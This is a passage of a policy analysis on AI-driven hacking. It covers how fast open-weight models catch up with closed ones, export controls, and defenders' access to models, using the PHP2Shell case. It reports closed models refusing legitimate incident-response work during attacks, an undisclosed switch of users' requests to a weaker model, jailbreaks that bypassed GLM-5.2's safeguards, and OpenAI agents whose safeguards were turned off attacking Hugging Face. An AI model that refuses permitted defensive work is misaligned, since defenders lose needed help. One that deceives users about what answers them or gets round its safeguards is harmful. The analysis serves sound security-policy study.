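The Israeli company A Security avoided this problem by building new web applications with planted flaws, which the models could not have memorized. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 found 93 percent and 86 percent of the flaws per run, at least as many as any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the closed models were commercial products from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not the restricted models available to defenders through special programs, and all seven models worked inside A Security's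 own attack system. The test suggests that open-weight models hardly lag behind ordinary commercial models in finding common web flaws, but it doesn't show how far they lag behind the frontier in exploiting difficult ones.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own headline figure for GLM-5.3, a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, human review of 759 crashes confirmed only 9 zero-days. A high CyberGym score is therefore a poor guide to how many new, serious flaws a model will find.

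AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but attackers have to pay for tokens, so a model's price also matters. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be 97 percent.

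That calculation overstates what the cheap model can do, because a model often gets stuck at the same step on each attempt, and repeated failures on a real network set off alarms. Even so, a test with equal token limits probably understates how useful a cheap model is to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

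Most of the evaluators have something to gain from their findings. Anthropic sells closed models and, as Tom's Hardware notes, published its findings while seeking regulation and considering a stock market listing. Z.ai benefits from appearing close to the frontier. A Security sells AI security tools and used its own attack system in its test. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and in 2025 the commerce secretary cited CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates".

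These interests would not all bias the estimates in the same direction, which makes agreement more convincing. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but NIST's four-month estimate supports Anthropic's claim that the lag was short. The best current estimate of the lag is about four to five months for short tasks and single exploits. The lag for long intrusions is less certain, and is probably seven months or more if Irregular's results are a better guide than those from Vals.

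### What makes capabilities spread

Several developers are reaching the same capabilities independently. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full simulated attack, and AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. It attributes the entire improvement to further training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). According to Axios, Z.ai had the model practice finding vulnerabilities. The two models appeared about two months apart. If Z.ai is right, a developer can add a lot of hacking skill without training a new base model, the stage where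 chip controls should matter most.

Further training also needs chips, and a shortage could still slow Chinese developers when the next advance requires a much larger base model. In June, Pukar Hamal of the security company SecurityPal AI said that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). GLM-5.3 suggests that these shortages did not stop Z.ai from catching up in at least one specialized skill.

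Attackers also need only one developer to catch up. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight systems. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of matching a given closed model within four months, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one would. Their chances are not fully independent, since they face the same chip shortages and learn from one another's publications. But with so many developers, restraint by one may not delay attackers for long.

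Distillation probably accounts for some of the speed, but nobody knows how much. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without authorization look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but don't match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber capabilities as a counterexample. Experts also disagree about how much Moonshot and other Chinese companies depend on distillation, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*.

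GLM-5.3 probably wasn't distilled from Mythos Preview, because only approved partners could use that model. Z.ai could have learned from public American models instead, although that is speculation. Either way, withholding Mythos Preview did not stop Z.ai from approaching that model's skill at building exploits within five months.

Better tools can make up for a weaker model. A model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that smaller open models with sophisticated harnesses can match frontier models, and cites Aisle's reproduction of Mythos Preview's discoveries. The evidence is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Closed models can also use better harnesses, so tools don't necessarily narrow the gap between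 open and closed models. But a new harness can improve an open-weight model that attackers downloaded months ago and that its developer can't withdraw.

After a capability has spread, falling prices let more people use it, much as one would expect from Toner's argument about cost. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

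Anthropic estimated that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built one working exploit chain from already public flaws for $20.40 in model fees and 20 minutes of a person's attention. This estimate covers a single success and is not an average of what an attacker would spend, including failures.

A large model may be free to download, but it costs money to run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that running a version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards would take enormous computing power. A novice with a laptop can't do that, but an organized group could rent the servers, and a smaller version such as Flash costs less to run.

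### Limits that open-weight developers set themselves

Z.ai's two-week delay is a very short version of the staged release that Toner and others recommend. The company said it would use the time for security checks and stronger safeguards, and it limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users at first, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require registration for their strongest security models.

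The delay made up 14 of the 143 days, or about a tenth. Two weeks is enough time for partners to scan some important software, but most owners could not install many fixes in that time. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not last much longer than the delay. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits in ten of the ExploitBench tasks.

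Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability itself. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in the data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed it from two stages of training, while keeping general programming. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It announced the measure a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

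On Moonshot's own test, the filter lowered the score from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, doubling the failure rate. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the filter set it back by less than one generation.

According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let outsiders test the model. Repeating Moonshot's test would not be enough to verify the safety benefit, because anyone with the weights can train the model further on hacking data. Evaluators should also measure how much money and expertise it takes to bring the filtered model back to 90.5 percent. If a criminal could do it in a weekend for a few thousand dollars, the filter would mainly stop novices. If it took a skilled team several months, filtering could lengthen the lag considerably, but only if other open-weight developers did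 the same.

### What would show that the lag is changing

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether the lag for long attacks is shrinking. OpenAI rated it "Critical" on September 1, 2026. If an open-weight model can complete about nine of the same ten Irregular scenarios by January 22, 2027, 143 days later, long attacks will have spread as quickly as exploit-building did after Mythos Preview. If none can do so by July 2027, the lag will have passed ten months, the top of the range that AISI measured in 2025.

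To compare the models convincingly, evaluators would have to use unpublished flaws, run the closed models without their filters, and set equal cost limits as well as equal token limits. They would also need tasks that the best model sometimes fails, because two models can both score near 100 percent on easier tasks even if one is far more capable.

The lag will be gone if a newly published open-weight model matches the best restricted model of the same month, on whole intrusions as well as single exploits. Evaluators can check this only if they have access to the restricted models. If developers stopped sharing their strongest models with AISI and CAISI, outsiders might conclude that the lag had disappeared only because they could no longer see how far ahead the closed models were.

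## What access limits have done in practice

The few months that closed models stay ahead are useful only if access limits keep attackers out during that time without stopping defenders from working. Governments and companies have tried such limits several times. So far, there is better evidence that the limits hindered defenders than that they hindered attackers, partly because defenders who are refused access complain in public, while prevented attacks leave no evidence.

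### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States, Russia and most of Europe belong to it, but China and Israel do not. In December 2013 the members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". They were aiming at companies that sold spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents.

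The members defined intrusion software roughly as software that evades or defeats a computer's protections, then either takes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They required licenses for products that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that this also described much of their own work. A working exploit makes a program run instructions from outside, so a researcher in Texas who explained one to a software maker in Germany might be exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google said it would need thousands of export licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because Japan's version was difficult to comply with.

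The United States went back to the other members, who in December 2017 exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It still required exporters to get a license to share vulnerability information with government-linked organizations in China, and Microsoft objected strongly, according to Programmer DD in *How New US Export Rules Could Restrict China's Cybersecurity Collaboration*.

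A definition based on function could not separate spyware from security research, because both use the same techniques. The members made progress once they asked what people were using the technology for. Use is harder to establish with an AI model. A company can document that it sent an exploit to a software maker, but a model's filter can check only the request, and an attacker can claim to be investigating an incident.

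The controls also did not end the spyware trade. Israel, for example, licensed exports by NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware.

### The American controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models that were already in use, Anthropic's public Fable 5 and its restricted Mythos 5. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

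The US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to a Reuters story cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The immediate cause of the controls was apparently a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found the jailbreak, which the government claimed gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

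Anthropic disputed this, saying the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials withdrew a model worldwide over a request that any defender might make.

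Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown identifies several ways in which Commerce stretched these powers:

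- It appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered a model's weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had taken the opposite view of cloud software, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it this power.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

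An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The reasoning behind the order could also apply to any cloud service that finds software flaws for foreign customers.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. On June 30 he told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either family of models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters reporting in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks analyzing and approving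 Fable 5, but these statements do not explain what, if anything, had changed in the model.

The suspension seems to have had little security benefit. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days into the suspension. Approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, about a tenth of the time an open-weight model had taken to catch up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. The order might still have stopped a foreign intelligence service from using the jailbreak, but no public evidence suggests that one was about to do so.

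The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to only a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. A June 2 executive order had just set up this kind of voluntary cooperation. A request avoids the legal problems of the Anthropic letter, but it gives the public even less to examine. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University think controls like those on Anthropic can only be temporary because other companies soon catch up (*Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, CyberScoop, 2026).

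### China's draft controls

Reuters reported on July 7 that Beijing might also put export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a government that wants to spread Chinese AI through its open-source strategy but worries about the danger of more capable models.

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft in Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license.

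According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), two of the proposed entries deal directly with hacking. China would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code or rewrites it to escape detection, if the technology passes certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. It would require a license to export AI technology that helps people discover vulnerabilities and exceeds certain benchmarks. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal writes in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the ministries chose licenses over a ban for vulnerability discovery because defenders use the technology too. AI technology for building exploits seems to fall between the two entries, so its treatment would depend heavily on how officials classify it.

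The ministries would also require licenses for the weights and other core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by October 20 and only four had passed 2 trillion parameters. None of the four came from Z.ai, so its GLM-5.3 would have fallen below both numerical thresholds despite its skill at building exploits. The top-ten test or the entry on vulnerability discovery might still have covered it.

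The exemptions are broad. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls. Using a restricted model over the internet would also be exempt, although installing one on servers abroad would count as an export. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said that exports for open-source AI development could receive automatic licenses upon registration. Akin mentions this option only for restricted technologies, so it presumably would not cover malware generation.

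The draft would therefore probably do more to stop a Chinese company from selling a specialized hacking system abroad than to stop it from publishing a general model that hacks well. It could also speed up some releases. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because weights already public by then would be exempt.

The spokesperson said the aim was to keep dangerous tools from "non-state actors or malicious entities", which is similar to the aim of American supporters of nonproliferation. But China also uses the catalogue for commercial leverage. China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The new draft covers solar panel manufacturing as well as AI.

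Public comment closed on November 15. The proposed bans and licenses had apparently not taken effect by early December, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still calls them a proposal. Registration, however, has been compulsory since October 16. A company that exports any of the 40 technologies must first report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, even if the export was already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision with such a requirement, and expects the government to use the information to decide what to license.

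The three sets of controls differ most in how they treat remote use and defenders:

| | Wassenaar since 2017 | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Tools and technology for intrusion software | Two families of models from one company | Malware generation, vulnerability discovery and leading models |
| Use over the internet | Not an export, in earlier US practice | An export | Outside the controls |
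| Already public technology | Exempt | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Exempt |
| Exemption for defenders | Disclosure and incident response | None for 14 days, then selected partners | No specific one in Akin's summary |

### Defenders whom the models refused

Most limits on defenders come from filters inside commercial models rather than export law. The best-known case followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the attacking agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

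During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use some leading closed models. The models "automatically blocked all of our requests", the engineer Lewis Tunstall told Swissinfo, as quoted in Ibrahim's *Switzerland's Open AI Model Could Help Guard The Web*. To reconstruct an attack, an investigator has to give the model the attacker's commands and code, which a filter can misclassify as the start of another attack. The agents that broke in were not blocked in this way because OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for a test.

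Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers without sending sensitive data to another company. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch delayed the response and was possible only because hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business. A hospital with two IT workers would probably have had to continue by hand.

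OpenCode, which makes a popular open-source coding agent, had a similar problem in October. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, citing Axios, reports that attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service, from some of its customers. The breach affected 1.4 percent of OpenCode console users. Some of the stolen keys gave access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and OpenCode connected the attack to large-scale distillation.

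Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's creators, said the attack lasted 48 hours and that his team had to run AI agents around the clock. The closed models helped at first but started refusing when the team examined code that might be malicious. The AI companies later canceled the stolen keys and dealt with charges for unauthorized use. The thieves were therefore probably using some of the same companies' models through other people's accounts while the team's requests were failing.

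OpenCode then gained access to Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI had launched after the Hugging Face attack. Suitable access was available by October, but OpenCode did not yet have it when the attack began.

Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. He accepts that the penalty was once justified, because closed models were far ahead of open-weight ones. He thinks it no longer is, because open-weight models have mostly caught up in reasoning and attackers can choose one that does not refuse. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

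The advice is sensible, but Cisco sells security products. Neither case shows how often ordinary companies run into the problem, because both victims were AI companies that rely on these models more than most defenders do. Bianco's argument also concerns fairly common tasks such as decoding malware. Closed models kept a larger lead in building difficult exploits and carrying out long intrusions, so filters on those tasks may still deny attackers help they cannot easily get elsewhere.

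### Emergency access during an attack

In a Mint opinion piece, Yale law students Dagher and Xiao propose a "911 for AI cyberdefense." An organization under attack could call the government and get monitored access to models without the usual filters for perhaps 72 hours. They argue that existing programs can't be relied on in an emergency. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI before the attack, and OpenAI accepted it during the attack only by coincidence.

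Verification is the hard part because an attacker could pose as a victim. The proposal would rely on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect American networks. CISA already knows the nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organizations enrolled in its free vulnerability scanning. Since late 2022, it has also issued more than 4,300 warnings to organizations that hackers were attacking them. If each warning included an offer of access, an impostor would have to convince CISA that an attack was happening, which is harder than deceiving someone over the phone.

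Dagher and Xiao also hope that impostors will fear prosecution, because lying to a federal agency is a crime. That threat would not deter many criminals abroad. An impostor could also get a working exploit within 72 hours, since untrained Anthropic engineers got one from Mythos Preview overnight. Even giving access to a real victim could be risky, because an intruder already inside its network might take over the emergency account.

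Developers could reduce these risks by limiting what emergency users can do. Hugging Face and OpenCode needed a model that would examine hostile code and reconstruct events, and neither reported needing one that would attack somebody else. An emergency access level that allowed malware analysis but refused to build exploits would have helped both, and an impostor would gain much less from it. Some victims would need more, however, because they need an exploit to test whether a suspected flaw is real.

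CISA might also lack the staff it would need to answer calls at night and decide within hours. The Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the agency's 2027 budget, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). As a cheaper first step, developers could approve likely victims in advance and turn on the extra permissions only after an organization reports an attack.

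### Countries without access

Access limits also affect which countries can defend themselves. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) focuses on middle powers, countries that matter internationally but do not lead in AI. Because Project Glasswing's first partners were mostly American, many governments and central banks elsewhere could not test the strongest models. They had trouble judging the threat and risked depending on American companies for their security.

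The best reply is that excluded countries still benefit when approved partners fix widely used software. Access was also starting to spread when Chatham House wrote. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to the European Union, and OpenAI had agreed to let the European Commission use its cyber model.

This reply works for shared software but less well for systems that only one country uses, such as a national tax system. Developers could help by letting trusted national cyber agencies decide which hospitals and utilities in their countries qualify for access, since an American company can't easily assess a water supplier in Kenya. Chatham House wants middle powers to negotiate jointly with the companies, which would make such an arrangement easier to get. Any policy would still exclude some countries, because some governments attack others.

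### Power over who gets access

The Stimson Center essay argues that access limits concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing systems. In one of its examples, Anthropic at first had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer Fable 5 requests that looked like distillation, without telling the user. Keeping this secret may have made distillation harder, but it also meant honest researchers could not tell which model they were studying. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible on June 11, two days after the release.

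Supporters of restriction can answer that a few companies control frontier models because training them is expensive, not because access is limited. Open-weight models also shorten the time any company controls a particular capability. The proposed CISA cuts would hurt cyber defenders even if every model were public. The Stimson Center essay concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

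The objection is more convincing when it concerns officials' discretion. Lutnick's order came after a public dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter became public, notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. There is no proof of that, but officials could not easily dispel the suspicion because they gave no criteria that they would apply to every developer.

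Clearer rules would help. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a technical threshold in its export-control list, so that every developer would know which capabilities require a license. Developers would still decide who gets their models, but they could publish their admission rules and let an outside body hear appeals from defenders they reject.

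### Trust among allies

Ferren warns in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (Council on Foreign Relations) that allies will not adopt American models if the developer can secretly weaken them or the government can withdraw them without notice. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly told other G7 leaders that the June order showed the danger of relying on American AI. The United States also depends on its allies' defenses; its military bases in Japan, for instance, use local power, water and communications.

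A supporter of restriction could reply that allies would lose even more trust in American models if criminals used one to shut down their hospitals. Ferren accepts some restrictions, but he wants Washington and the developers to decide openly and consistently when to restrict a capability. Advance notice and a standing exemption for allied infrastructure operators would probably have avoided much of the damage in June.

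Such rules would reduce allies' dependence on American decisions without ending it, because a future government could change them. Switching to Chinese services would not clearly solve this problem, especially if Beijing adopts its draft rules requiring licenses to install leading models abroad. An ally's most secure supply is an open-weight model it has already downloaded, because neither Washington nor Beijing can take it back. Restricting closed models too abruptly therefore gives allies a reason to support the open releases that nonproliferation is meant to prevent.

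### Bad design and unavoidable costs

Some of these harms came from poor design. Commerce could have given Anthropic time to separate foreign users from American ones, or exempted approved defenders on the first day. OpenAI could have processed OpenCode's application sooner. Faster vetting and more levels of access would prevent many such cases without helping attackers much.

But even a well-run program rejects some defenders and admits some attackers, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. If 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply, a strict check that rejects 20 percent of the defenders and admits 2 percent of the attackers would exclude 1,980 defenders and let in 2 attackers. A looser check that rejects 5 percent of the defenders and admits 10 percent of the attackers would exclude 495 defenders and let in 10 attackers. The developer has to decide whether helping 1,485 more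 defenders is worth admitting eight more attackers, however quickly it processes applications.

Better evidence can reduce both errors. A CISA warning, a record of responsibly reported flaws or a national agency's recommendation helps a developer recognize a real defender. People with none of these, such as a newcomer who maintains a small open-source project alone, will still find it hard to prove they are honest. The looser check probably makes sense for malware analysis, where one more attacker gains little, while building exploits probably requires the strict check because eight more attackers could do serious damage.

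## How fast defenders can find and fix flaws

When defenders use a strong model to find a flaw, someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, release it, and install it on every affected machine. In some cases, AI has cut the time needed to find and confirm a flaw from months to days. The remaining steps still take weeks or months because people have to agree on a change, test it, and install it on systems that others rely on.

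Two flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, went through all of these steps in 2026. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the audit began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | 0 | The security company Calif starts auditing PHP |
| August 11 | 12 | Calif reports a way to exploit one of the flaws |
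| August 24 | 25 | Wiz, another security company, sends its own report |
| October 17 | 79 | Amazon's sensors record an attempted attack |
| October 21 | 83 | PHP's developers release the fixes |
| November 19 | 112 | More than half of the exposed servers still lack them |

### Finding the flaws

Both flaws come from how PHP handles a failure partway through a web request. If PHP runs out of memory, for example, it can leave behind half-prepared data or remnants of an earlier request and then treat them as valid. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década* (2026) reports that nearly every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, has at least one of the flaws.

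PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years, so some headlines called it two years old. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) summarizes a review of the incident from the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language. In 2024 the Foundation commissioned an outside security audit. While fixing problems found in the audit, a contract developer noticed signs of the out-of-memory flaw. Nobody knew how to exploit it, so the developers worked on clearer problems first.

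According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), Calif began its own audit on July 30, 2026, at the Foundation's request. The work was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program in which AI models and security engineers help open-source projects. By August 11, Calif researcher Ryan Austin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to show that the problem from 2024 could let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI's researchers identified the same cause that day, and Calif sent a working demonstration three days later.

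Wiz, which belongs to Google, found a flaw in PHP by accident. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which retells a report in TIME, Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal, another program for building websites. Eight hours later, the agent reported that Drupal was not affected but that it had noticed a problem in PHP itself. Tzadik at first assumed the model was wrong. He and his colleagues then spent several days working out how the flaw behaved and reproducing it.

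Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with one additional flaw. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI's announcement credits Wiz with independently finding and reporting both flaws. OpenAI's version is probably right, since the company helped coordinate the response and had no reason to give a Google subsidiary extra credit. It also fits the Foundation's review, according to which Wiz reported further ways to attack PHP on August 24, after Calif had already reported both flaws.

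Two teams found the same flaws within weeks, which suggests that others could have found them too. How much credit the models deserve is less clear. Wiz says the models let one researcher do in a week what would have taken a large team months. Austin mostly credits his knowledge of PHP's past flaws, including a similar one that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004. Someone who didn't know that history might have used a model to search in the wrong place, although Tzadik's agent found the problem without looking for it.

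Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody would ever have exploited these flaws without AI, so that finding them created the danger. This argument would be stronger if only Calif and Wiz had had suitable models. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on general release, and an attacker who found the flaws first would have had no reason to tell PHP's developers.

### What a widely available model means for restriction

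Restricting only models stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol would not have prevented this discovery. Governments would have had to restrict a general model that people buy for ordinary work, or at least make it refuse to do this kind of research for anyone without approval.

OpenAI had already relaxed its filters for approved users through a program called Daybreak. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a test by the security company Hacktron, says Austin worked under that program. Austin says he used no special model and no tools that other people couldn't get. Both statements can be true, because the model was the same one other customers used. An anonymous customer who made the same requests might have met more refusals, and OpenAI could have noticed the account.

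Such limits may matter more after someone has found a flaw. Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only with Anthropic's approval, succeeded in about three and a half hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. None of the three open-weight models succeeded. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working locally but had not broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step.

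The test covered only one target, and Hacktron has a stake in the subject. But the result agrees with the earlier evidence that open-weight models are further behind on long, difficult tasks than on short ones. If criminals had to rely on open-weight models to adapt the exploit, access limits on closed models probably gave website owners some extra time. The limits gave little protection against attackers skilled enough to adapt it themselves.

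### Checking what the models report

AI models produce reports much faster than most projects can judge them. Since July 2026, PHP's security team has published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated an earlier one or described something nobody could reproduce.

A working exploit quickly confirms that a suspected flaw can be exploited, and the strongest models can help produce one. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, got access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and tested it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the model would write code to trigger a suspected flaw, run it, and try a different theory if it failed. Other leading models found many of the same flaws but often stopped after a thoughtful description, which left Cloudflare's engineers to work out whether anyone could exploit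 them.

Project Glasswing's participants have found more than 10,000 flaws, but that number is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is, since almost none of the first ones had a fix when Anthropic announced the project. Patch the Planet, which the security firm Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, had a similar imbalance on a smaller scale. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that engineers and models found hundreds of bugs in the first week, while the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. The gap was partly due to timing, because many other findings were still going through confidential disclosure.

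Suppose a project receives 40 reports a month, of which 10 are real. Its volunteers can check 50 reports and repair 12 flaws a month, so they keep up. AI then raises the number of reports to 200, of which 40 are real. If the volunteers still check only 50, chosen at random, they will find about 10 of the real flaws and leave about 30 unread. If AI helps them check all 200, they will find all 40 real flaws but can still repair only 12, so the list of known, unrepaired flaws grows by 28 a month.

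OpenAI drew much the same conclusion in June. It said that its models were finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them and called patching the new bottleneck, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). Under the Patch the Planet program, security engineers review the models' findings before a project's maintainers see them, and help write and test the repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* presents this as a way to reduce the burden on maintainers. It should do so as long as there are enough engineers, but the security firm Trail of Bits had to commit its entire research organization to the first round.

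Some maintainers welcome the models anyway. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, said in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that Linux's maintainers were "already overworked before AI" and that Mythos Preview made their lives a lot better. He spoke in the week of the announcement, when the maintainers had only begun to experiment with it.

### Why the repair took 71 days

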